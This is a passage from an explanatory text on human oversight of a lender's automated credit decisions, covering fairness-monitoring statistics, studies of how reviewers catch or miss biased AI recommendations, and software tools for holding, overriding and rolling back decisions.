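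The monitor uses these shifts to update old observations. If an applicant had a score of 4 in March and recorded repayments have since raised her group's average by 0.3, she now counts as 4.3. The estimate for the group is the average of the updated scores. In the paper's simulations, a bank that only maximised profit ended up with a smaller gap in scores than one that also enforced equal opportunity. Enforcing equal opportunity can lead to more loans that people in the disadvantaged group can't repay, which lowers their scores.

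### Small groups, intersections and missing traits

A gap between two broad groups can hide a larger gap between subgroups. Suppose the lender's system approves 60% of both men and women in group A, but in group B it approves 90 of 150 men (60%) and 60 of 150 women (40%). The overall gap between the groups is 10 points, but it comes entirely from a 20-point gap among women.

Checking every combination of traits is difficult because some combinations are rare and every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. The usual remedy for false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error by the number of tests. With the 40 combinations from the previous section, the sceptic would have to reach $800 instead of $20. A combination with ten applicants a day and a ten-point disadvantage would take about a month to trigger an alarm if it were the only one tested, and more than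 two months with the correction.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies faster ways to combine the evidence. One is to multiply the sceptic's wealth across all groups and raise the alarm when the product reaches $20. If she has only $1.10 in each of 40 games, no single game is near $800, but the product is about $45. This works well when the system disadvantages many groups slightly, but when it disadvantages only one, losses in the other games can cancel the evidence. Bharti and colleagues therefore build a balanced test that nearly matches the Bonferroni correction when few groups are affected and is much faster when many are.

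Multiplying is only valid if the games are independent, so the lender couldn't use the same group A applicants as partners in all 40. An alarm from the product also tells reviewers only that the system disadvantages at least one group, whereas under the Bonferroni correction they know which game reached $800.

All these monitors require each applicant's group, which the lender may not have. Suppose the true gap is ten points, and 50 of the 300 applicants in group B don't state their group. If the system approved 40 of those 50, the monitor counts 110 approvals among the other 250 and reports a gap of 16 points. If the system approved only ten of them, the monitor counts 140 approvals among the other 250 and reports a gap of four points.

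The lender could guess the missing traits from names or addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups together. If the guesses are right for 80% of people in each group, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions, the ten-point gap shrinks to about five. A monitor using guessed traits can therefore miss a gap that would have triggered an alarm with accurate data.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

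Approval rates are available immediately, but measuring equal opportunity requires knowing who would repay. Cano and colleagues note that fairness research usually assumes this becomes known whether or not the bank approves the loan. The 2023 monitor for changing credit scores doesn't need repayment data for people the bank refused, but it is designed as if repayment were immediate, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may come later.

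The delay can distort the figures as well as postpone them. On a two-year loan, a borrower who stops paying in the third month is recorded as a default almost immediately, while a reliable borrower doesn't finish repaying until month 24. Early results therefore contain too many defaults. The lender can avoid this by waiting until every loan issued in a given month has reached the end of its term, but by then it may have replaced the model.

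No one observes the outcome for people the system refuses, and the remaining data can be misleading. In the first section's table, reliable applicants have a 90% chance of approval in group A and an 80% chance in group B. Among approved applicants, however, 360 of 420 in group A repay (86%), compared with 120 of 150 in group B (80%). Someone who saw only these repayment figures might conclude that the system is too lenient with group B.

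The lender can't calculate those last two percentages from its own records. If none of the 150 people it refused in group B would have repaid, the system approved every reliable applicant in the group. If all 150 would have repaid, it approved only 120 of 270, or 44%.

The lender could narrow this range by approving some refused applicants at random. If it did this for 30 of the 150 and six repaid, each of the six would represent five refused applicants, which suggests that about 30 of the 150 were reliable. Chugg and colleagues use the same kind of weighting to run their test on uneven samples. But with only 30 loans, the true number could plausibly be from about 9 to 51, and 24 of the 30 borrowers would have defaulted. So during the hold window, reviewers mostly have to work with approval rates.

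### From an alarm to a list of cases

An alarm alerts the reviewers that the rates differ, but the reviewers can only change individual recommendations. The system refuses 430 applications a day and they have time to assess 96 in full, so they have to choose which ones to assess.

A good place to start is a feature that many of the refused applicants in group B share. Suppose the reviewers divide the day's applicants by whether they live on wages from several part-time jobs:

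| Recommended approvals | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Several part-time jobs | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 416 of 680 (61%) | 138 of 240 (57.5%) |
| All applicants | 420 of 700 (60%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Most of the original gap comes from the system's low approval rate for people with several jobs, who are much more common in group B. Among everyone else, the gap is less than four points, which could easily be chance. The system refused 64 people with several jobs, 48 from group B and 16 from group A, and the reviewers can read all their files in a day. They should include the 16 from group A, because otherwise two people with the same kind of income would be treated differently depending on their group.

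The table doesn't show that the system is wrong about these applicants. Their incomes may be less steady, and with only 16 approvals a day the lender has little evidence about how well they repay. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since anyone who tries enough features will find one that seems to explain a gap. The reviewers can check whether the pattern appears again in the next day's applications.

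That leaves time for 32 more files. Some could come from applicants just below the approval threshold, where a small error can change the outcome. This would miss applicants whom bias has pushed far below the threshold, such as one who scores 0.35 but should have scored 0.60. The individual fairness monitor could find some of them by comparing their files with similar ones. Reviewing a few refusals picked at random would show what kinds of mistakes the other methods miss.

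To override a recommendation, the reviewer still needs a reason specific to that applicant. She might find that someone with three jobs has earned the same total every month for five years, and that the system treated each job as unstable. The alarm is a good reason to look for such evidence, but not to override without it, because most of the people refused in group B would not have repaid.

The alarm may also come too late for the people whose cases triggered it. If it takes three days of applications to build up enough evidence, the letters from the first two days have already gone out, and the reviewers can change only the third day's recommendations.

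Once reviewers begin to override the system, the monitor should count the system's recommendations separately from the final decisions. If the reviewers approve 15 more people in group B, the final approval rates are 60% and 55%. A monitor that counted only final decisions would show that the gap had halved, even though the system was still recommending refusals at the same rate.

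## How well people notice and reject biased recommendations

Even with a well-chosen list of files, a reviewer can miss biased refusals or reverse sound ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, suggest analysing this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The theory has separate measures for sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell biased recommendations from sound ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she objects. Psychologists call the tendency to object "response bias", a term that does not refer to unfair treatment.

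### Skill and readiness to object

Suppose 30 of the lender's 150 refusals in group B are biased. The reviewers spend about 13 minutes reading each of the 150 files, and they reverse 60% of the biased refusals and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Reversed | Left to stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased refusals | 18 (hits) | 12 (misses) | 30 |
| Sound refusals | 12 (false alarms) | 108 (correct rejections) | 120 |

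The 30 reversals raise group B's approvals from 150 to 180, or 60%, the same rate as in group A. But 12 biased refusals still stand, and 12 correct refusals were reversed. As before, reversing 30 of group B's refusals at random would also have closed the gap.

Signal detection theory distinguishes these two sets of reviewers. The hit rate H is the share of biased refusals they reverse, and the false alarm rate F is the share of sound ones they reverse:

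sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. The lender's reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, compared with 0 for reviewers who choose at random. Their criterion is about 0.5, and a positive value means they lean towards leaving recommendations alone.

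The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that plain accuracy mixes the two quantities. The lender's reviewers judge 126 of the 150 refusals correctly, or 84%, but someone who confirmed every refusal without opening a file would score 80%.

Reviewers with the same skill can also produce very different results. The next table keeps sensitivity at 1.5 and changes only the criterion.

| Criterion | Biased refusals reversed | Sound refusals reversed | Approval rate in group B |
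|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (reluctant to object) | 13 of 30 | 6 of 120 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 18 of 30 | 12 of 120 | 60% |
| 0 (readier to object) | 23 of 30 | 27 of 120 | 67% |

The best criterion depends on how common biased refusals are and how much each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for the lender becomes

β* = (sound refusals ÷ biased refusals) × (V_sound + C_wrong) ÷ (V_biased + C_missed).

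V_sound is the value of leaving a sound refusal alone, and V_biased is the value of reversing a biased one. C_wrong is the harm of reversing a sound refusal, and C_missed is the harm of missing a biased one. A reviewer should object only when the evidence in a file is at least β* times as likely under a biased refusal as under a sound one. The lender has four sound refusals for every biased one, so if both kinds of mistake matter equally, β* is 4 and the best criterion is about 0.9. If missing a biased refusal is four times as bad as a wrong reversal, β* is 1 and the best criterion is 0. If a lender only tells its reviewers to use their judgement, each reviewer has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

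Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well reviewers detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. The figure of 30 counts every refused applicant in group B who would have repaid, including about 15 whose refusals ordinary error would explain. Under a standard that excluded them, a reviewer's hit rate could differ even if she handled every file the same way.

The effect on the gap also depends on which group's files the reviewers read. If they applied the same skill and criterion to the 280 refusals in group A, where 40 applicants would have repaid, they would make 24 right and 24 wrong reversals, and group A's approval rate would rise to 67%. The gap would return to seven points, so the reviewers closed it earlier only because they reviewed one group's refusals and not the other's.

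Measuring individual reviewers is harder because each of the four sees only seven or eight biased refusals a day. If a reviewer catches all of hers, her hit rate is 100% and the formula gives infinite sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to the hits and a whole case to the total, and does the same for false alarms.

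Researchers have only recently measured both quantities for discrimination. According to Jakob (2026), psychologists have often used these terms to describe how people detect discrimination, but have mostly speculated about the role of each component.

### Two experiments with biased recommendations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and decided how much money to pay back to a lender. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models used neither trait.

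Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either kind of model, and they followed neither closely. When a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Yet the generic models changed who was successful. The professionals favoured women and Germans without AI, but with a generic model they favoured men instead of women and still favoured Germans. The fair models removed the preference for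 women but did not reduce the nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low reliance as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice. The participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

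People followed the AI much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The experiment covered 528 people in the United States, recruited online, and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four were equally qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to favour one group by picking both of its men and only one from the other.

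The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Some were balanced, and some had a moderate racial bias based on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. Others had a severe bias and always recommended both men from the same group. The results below are for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
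|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Even participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were influenced by them. Severe bias in line with racial stereotypes changed their choices by only about four percentage points on average, but severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues infer that people resist familiar forms of bias more readily.

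Participants picked the unsuitable candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 trials, which suggests that some were not reading carefully. The researchers removed those trials, and another 429 because of a mistake in the recommendations.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The 55% and 90% figures differ partly because they measure different things. Wilson and colleagues' 90% is how often participants picked two candidates from the favoured group and one from the other, instead of the reverse. At that rate, the favoured group receives about 63% of the interview places, compared with 50% if participants have no preference. That is still a large effect, but the two results are closer than these percentages suggest.

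The studies also differed in how much set the candidates apart. Wilson and colleagues made four of the candidates equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI and had little else to base a choice on. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income, age and interview score, and the professionals had written down which of these they valued before seeing any recommendations. They had their own reasons for choosing, and money depended on the result.

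Only the European professionals were warned that their AI might discriminate. Wilson and colleagues told participants that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time. The participants could hardly have discovered the bias on their own because each saw only three sets of recommendations, and even a system that picked two of the four good candidates at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time.

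Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Professional experience may also matter. But the biased AI changed outcomes in both experiments, including among people who knew about the bias and ignored most of the advice. A small effect on each decision is enough to disadvantage a group when it always goes in the same direction.

### A system that became less reliable

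A system can also go wrong after people have learned to trust it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set it to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

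The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last block. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so a physician could be right only by overriding it. They accepted 42% of these recommendations, even though the system had been failing for some time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

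Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. People working with a system should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The physicians missed the first standard at the start, when they scored 81% and the system scored 90%. They missed the second in the three later blocks, when they did worse than physicians judging the same recordings unaided.

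The experiment tested whether physicians notice errors, but it did not compare how the system treated different groups of patients. Bias against one group may be harder to notice, since the system can still give good recommendations for everyone else. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is hard to tell how much of the final drop came from the wrong recommendations. In practice, reliability might also fall more slowly than in the experiment, or rise and fall over time.

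Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, probably explains some of these results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a stronger example from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. The study had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

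### How a recommendation changes the criterion

Recommendations can affect how much evidence people require even if people's accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, with or without additional help, and others had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

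Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations had a lower criterion than people without AI, meaning they needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. The difference was 0.19 for recommendations alone and 0.34 when the system also gave explanations and signs of uncertainty. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as those without AI. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but this knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

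Word puzzles are very different from loan decisions, and the experiment doesn't show which way a loan reviewer's criterion would move. But if seeing "refuse" on the screen made the lender's reviewers more reluctant to object, and raised their criterion by 0.34, they would make about 14 right and six wrong reversals instead of 18 and 12. Overall accuracy would rise from 84% to 85%, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would see a small improvement, even though the number of biased refusals left standing would grow from 12 to 16.

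### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers might be less influenced by a recommendation if they make up their minds before seeing it. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half of their physicians first classify each recording and rate their confidence. These physicians then saw the recommendation, could listen again, and gave a final answer.

Having physicians answer before they saw the AI's recommendation did not help. Their unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they abandoned some correct ones after seeing the AI's. In the last block, their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the recommendation from the start. With 24 people in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain, but its direction was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

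The physicians' confidence may explain why. Those who answered first became less sure of their unaided judgements during the experiment, even though those judgements had not got worse, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led them to doubt themselves instead of the system. If so, a lender that asks for independent judgements should be careful about what it tells reviewers about the system's overall performance.

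Withholding the recommendation might work better, since people in Benk and Miller's experiment who received none kept their usual criterion. However, they were no more accurate and took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. That extra time would matter to reviewers who already lack the time to read most refusals.

### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers by showing what the system relied on. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. The AI was wrong about six of them, always in line with stereotypes. It classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

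Some participants saw only the recommendations. Others also saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI. These words were either relevant to the job, such as "research", or associated with gender, such as "husband". Everyone saw the same recommendations, so the only difference was how the AI appeared to have reached them.

Neither type of explanation made people significantly more or less accurate. Average accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered words. People who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's university summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, but these overrides were no more accurate. Among participants who saw explanations, those who considered the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who considered it fairest. They overrode both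 correct and incorrect recommendations more often.

Even so, one measure of fairness improved. Without explanations, participants wrongly classified 41% of the women professors as teachers, but only 22% of the men, a gap of 19 points. With gendered words highlighted, the gap shrank to ten points, partly because participants misclassified fewer women and partly because they misclassified more men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. As with the lender's equal approval rates, the smaller gap did not reflect better judgement. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have changed people's criterion for each group without improving their sensitivity.

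This also gives a provider an easy way to discourage overrides. If the system's explanations show only features that seem legitimate, reviewers will probably trust it more, even if those features stand in for a protected trait. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a provider can design explanations to hide the use of sensitive features.

The medical evidence is also discouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which recommendations from a systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

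The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues is less of an exception than it appears, because it probably exaggerates the improvement. People who saw charts of the AI's ethnic bias were right in 63% of their decisions to deny parole, compared with 45% when they worked without AI. But half of the candidates reoffended, and people working without AI were right about 60% of the time overall, so more than half of all their denials put together must have been correct. The 45% is lower because it is an average over participants who made only eight decisions each, some of whom may have denied parole once or not at all.

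### Bias tests and instructions

Many employers use implicit association tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study spent about five minutes on one, sorting words and pictures while software measured how quickly they associated racial groups with high or low status. Some took the test before choosing candidates and others afterwards.

Participants who took the test first chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because although the order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, no direct comparison between groups was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. The effect appeared across the experiment as a whole, and Wilson and colleagues report no sign that the test changed how closely people followed the AI. The test may have reminded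 participants of stereotypes in general, in which case a short written reminder might work as well.

*Reducing discrimination*, a set of psychology experiments without AI, helps explain what a reminder could achieve. Asking people not to favour a particular group reduced their bias but not the random error in their judgements, while giving them more or less time changed only the random error. An instruction combining the request with a minimum time affected both, and hiding demographic information reduced both.

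For the lender, this suggests that a reminder about group B and a longer hold window would solve different problems. Hiding each applicant's group from reviewers might reduce their own bias, but it would also make it harder for them to recognise a refusal caused by the system's bias against that group. To avoid this, one reviewer could assess the application without knowing the group, and another could investigate why the system refused it.

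### Practice and known failures

Reviewers might also improve by learning where a system tends to fail. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 people used an AI's recommendations with one of five kinds of information about its performance. They made better decisions when shown how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when it was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. The participants did not report understanding the system any better, which Wang takes as a sign that people learn when to rely on a system more through exposure than explanation.

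The lender could apply this by showing its record for similar applicants next to each recommendation. For an applicant with several part-time jobs, the screen might show how often reviewers reversed similar refusals and how many of those borrowers repaid.

Practice with feedback is less certain to work. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants solved ten practice puzzles with feedback, then ten test puzzles without it, and every group was more sensitive on the test. People who had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendations improved most. However, those who received recommendations, with or without explanations, also lowered their criterion further between practice and test.

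Even with feedback, people may struggle to recognize a mistake that an AI keeps repeating. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The medicine actually worked equally well for both groups, and the physicians saw the result each time they gave it, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. The lender's reviewers get no such feedback on the applicants they refuse.

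The lender would therefore have to make its own practice cases. It could take applications that the system approved and change a detail that should not matter, such as the postcode, until the system refused them. If it mixed these with refusals that experienced assessors had confirmed, it would know which refusals a reviewer should reverse. None of these experiments tested this kind of practice on biased recommendations, so the lender would have to check whether it works.

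The lender could use the same files to measure each reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate, but it would need many of them. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30 biased refusals, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. The lender would need her decisions on about 370 biased refusals to estimate it to within five percentage points either way.

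## Tools for holding, changing and replacing recommendations

A reviewer who disagrees with a refusal must be able to change it before the letter goes out, without delaying other applications.

### One refusal from score to letter

Suppose an applicant from group B with three part-time jobs applies to the lender. The model gives her a score of 0.44, below the approval threshold of 0.50, and recommends refusing her. The software saves the recommendation but doesn't send the refusal letter yet. Because the reviewers have asked to see refusals of people with several jobs, it also adds her case to the review queue, the list of cases waiting for a person to check.

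At 2:20, a reviewer opens the file and sees that the applicant has earned the same total every month for five years. She changes the refusal to an approval and records her reason, all within six minutes. At six, when the eight-hour hold window ends, the software releases the decision by sending the approval letter and instructing the payments system to prepare the loan.

If 64 of 1,000 applications pause for review, the other 936 can continue, because the software runs a separate copy of the process for each one. In Serverless Land's *Wait for callback*, a template for building such processes on Amazon's cloud service, a copy that reaches a step needing human approval sends out a unique code and pauses. It continues only when the code comes back with a message that the step succeeded or failed.

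The pause has to come before any step that affects the applicant. If another program uses the model's scores directly, for example to exclude people with low scores from a cheaper loan, an applicant can lose that offer while the reviewer is still reading her file.

A fixed evening deadline also means that some refusals are held for longer than others. If someone applies at 5:45 p.m., a flagged refusal is held for 15 minutes instead of eight hours. The lender could avoid this by holding each flagged refusal for 24 hours from the time of the recommendation.

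### When nobody reviews the case in time

A deployer can set a maximum time for a paused step. If the step exceeds it on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the record of the process shows a timeout. *How to handle execution timeouts in AWS Step Functions* warns that a process with no limit can look "stuck" to the user, and explains how to make a timeout trigger another step automatically. The lender still has to choose that step.

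If the refusal goes out automatically, some applicants will be refused on busy afternoons without anyone checking their cases. If the case stays on hold, the applicant waits for money she may need, and most of the people waiting belong to group B. Automatic approval would give loans to some people who can't repay them. This setting also determines whether the reviewers are in the loop or on the loop.

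Datadog, which sells software for managing changes to live computer systems, takes the cautious option with scheduled changes. If nobody has reviewed a change by its planned start time, it does not start automatically. The reviewer sees a warning and chooses whether to cancel the change or start it now. The lender could likewise hold an unreviewed flagged refusal for one more day, move it to the front of the morning queue and tell the applicant that a person is still looking at it. Unflagged refusals would go out at the deadline.

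This works only if few cases are left over each day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, calculates the backlog as

Q(tomorrow) = max(0, Q(today) + A − K),

where Q is the review time that waiting cases still need, A is the time that new cases need, and K is the time the reviewers have.

### Choosing 240 of 430 refusals

A full assessment takes twenty minutes, but suppose a reviewer can check the main reasons for a refusal in six. Four reviewers working six hours each could then check 240 refusals a day. If all 430 daily refusals joined the queue, it would grow by 190 cases a day, and 950 people would be waiting after five days. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends capping the queue, so that overload leads to an open decision about who gets a review rather than a hidden drop in quality.

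Since the alarm was about group B, the reviewers might check all 150 refusals in that group and a random 90 of the 280 in group A. Of all the refused applicants, 30 in group B and 40 in group A would have repaid. Suppose the reviewers are as accurate as in the previous section, reversing 60% of wrong refusals and 10% of sound ones.

| Plan | Wrong refusals corrected in group A | Wrong refusals corrected in group B | Reliable applicants approved in group A | Reliable applicants approved in group B |
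|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 90% | 80% |
| All of group B and 90 from group A | 8 of 40 | 18 of 30 | 92% | 92% |
| 240 at random from both groups | 13 of 40 | 10 of 30 | 93% | 87% |

Checking all of group B corrects slightly more wrong refusals in total than random selection does, and it removes the gap in equal opportunity. But a reliable applicant who was refused has a 60% chance of a correction in group B and only a 19% chance in group A. Someone in group A could fairly complain that her file went unopened because of her group. Random selection gives every reliable applicant who was refused the same chance of a correction, about one in three, but leaves most of the gap in place.

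The lender can partly answer this complaint by choosing files according to the suspected cause. The 90 places for group A should include the 16 refused applicants with several part-time jobs, and the reviewers could draw the other 74 at random from the remaining 264.

The reviewers could also check all 430 refusals, spending about three minutes and twenty seconds on each. If they still caught 37% of the wrong refusals, they would correct as many as under the plan that favours group B. Everyone would get the same attention, though hurried reviewers would probably make more random errors in both directions.

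Software can also test each refusal individually and rank the refusals by the results. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that replaces a candidate's protected traits, and features closely linked to them, with those of the advantaged group and measures how far the score moves. In tests on public data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when ranking by group membership. An earlier version, which ranked decisions by how much of the score came from protected features, did worse than chance because it ignored how close each candidate was to the threshold.

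The 55% figure overstates the tool's performance, because Barach counts candidates as harmed if the same replacement of traits would reverse their rejection. The tool also misses any feature that nobody has listed as linked to a protected trait. Even so, the comparison shows that group membership alone is a poor way to identify the individuals to review.

Another approach is to review the cases closest to the threshold. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) recommends this for academic peer review, where an extra opinion is most likely to change the result for a borderline paper. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) also favours human review where it may change the decision, but warns that a biased AI signal can lead to less human scrutiny of some groups' work. It recommends a full review of some randomly chosen cases. The lender could set aside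 24 of its 240 checks for this.

### Changing one case

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes intervention as an option between stopping a system and letting it run. He sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require, from delaying a case at the lowest level to changing several interdependent cases at the highest. The levels come from a theory of how people plan their actions, and he has not tested them in experiments.

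The reviewer can change a case by reversing the outcome or by correcting the information behind it. If the software has read a monthly salary of $4,000 as $400, she should correct the salary and run the model again, because the same figure probably affects the size of the loan and the interest rate. If she only changes "refuse" to "approve", the applicant may get a rate meant for someone earning a tenth as much. If the information is correct but the recommendation is still wrong, the reviewer has to reverse the outcome and set the terms herself.

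When the system produces a ranked list, helping one person can hurt another. Suppose an employer interviews the top five of ten candidates, and a manager moves someone from eighth place to fourth. The candidate in fifth place drops to sixth and loses the interview, perhaps without anyone having read that file. Before the manager saves the change, the screen should show who would lose an interview. If the employer can add a sixth interview, it can correct the mistake without taking an interview away from anyone else.

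A reviewer who is unsure can send the case to a colleague. The EDPS distinguishes two ways of doing this. The colleague can check the first reviewer's decision, which allows time for reflection and makes both of them accountable. Or the two can judge the case without seeing each other's answers, so that the first judgement doesn't influence the second. Either way, the second check takes the place of a check on someone else's case. If the lender's reviewers check 40 cases twice, they can cover only 200 people, and if they check every case twice, only 120.

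### Changing a whole class of cases

Software teams often use feature flags, which are switches that change how part of a running program behaves without new code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, explains that emergency switches have to work very quickly, so operators should not have to wait for engineers to release a new version. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for managing feature flags, lets customers apply a flag to people with certain characteristics, such as location, and set an expiry date.

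The lender could use such a flag in a temporary rule that, until Friday, sends every refusal of an applicant with several part-time jobs to a reviewer. At 64 refusals a day, this would take about a quarter of the reviewers' time. Automatically approving all 64 would take none of their time, but review is safer because the lender has little evidence about how many of these applicants would repay.

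The rule should end automatically, because people forget to end it. Herrmann gives the example of truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking system where cars merge onto a motorway, to avoid unnecessary braking, and sometimes fail to switch it back on. He suggests a button that suspends the system for a set time and signals when it is active again. But if the lender's rule expires on Friday and the model hasn't changed, the same refusals will go out unchecked again, so the software should warn the person responsible a day or two earlier.

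Engineers reduce the risk of a new rule by applying it to a few users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines this practice, canarying, as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and an evaluation of it. In Hodgson's example, a team starts with 1% of its users. The lender has only 80 applicants with several jobs a day, so 1% would be fewer than one of them. It would need a much larger share, such as half, to learn anything within a week. Until the trial ended, two people with the same income could get different treatment by chance. This is easier to defend when chance determines who gets an extra review than when it determines who gets a loan.

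If the reviewers suspect one of the model's inputs, such as postcode, they could disable it by giving everyone the same neutral value. The applicant whose score rose from 0.48 to 0.56 when a reviewer changed her postcode to the one across the road might then get her loan. But someone with a score of 0.52 and a favourable postcode might fall below the threshold. The model could also pick up the same information from another input, such as the branch where a person applied. And because the provider trained the model with postcodes, its other scores may become less accurate without them.

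The lender could also move applicants with several jobs to a fallback. If the reviewers assessed all 80 by hand, at twenty minutes each, they would need 1,600 minutes but have only 1,440. Assessing just the 64 refusals would leave time for 26 quick checks of other applicants.

The lender could instead use a simple rule, such as approving anyone whose combined income covered the repayments in every month of the past two years. This rule can be biased too, since it would refuse a woman who had taken unpaid maternity leave. Hodgson advises teams to test the fallback setting as well as the one they expect to use. The lender should also track the fallback's approval rates separately.

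### Undoing a decision after release

Herrmann says operators should be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary. For decisions about people, these are separate tasks, because switching off a faulty rule protects future applicants but doesn't undo its effects on earlier ones.

If a lender refuses an applicant by mistake, it can send a second letter offering the loan, but by then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the flat she wanted to rent. A mistaken approval is harder to undo once the borrower has spent the money. The lender also has to correct every other system that received the decision, such as the payments system or a shared credit file, which it can do only if the software recorded where the decision was sent.

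### Permissions, previews and conflicting edits

A mistaken rule for a whole class of applicants can affect hundreds of people before anyone notices, so the lender could let any reviewer reverse a single refusal but require a second person to approve a new rule. LaunchDarkly's *Approval request settings* let an organisation choose how many approvals a change needs and whether people can approve their own requests. But the approval process does not cover deleting a flag, so someone who needs approval to change a protective rule might still be able to delete it, unless the organisation has separately denied them that power.

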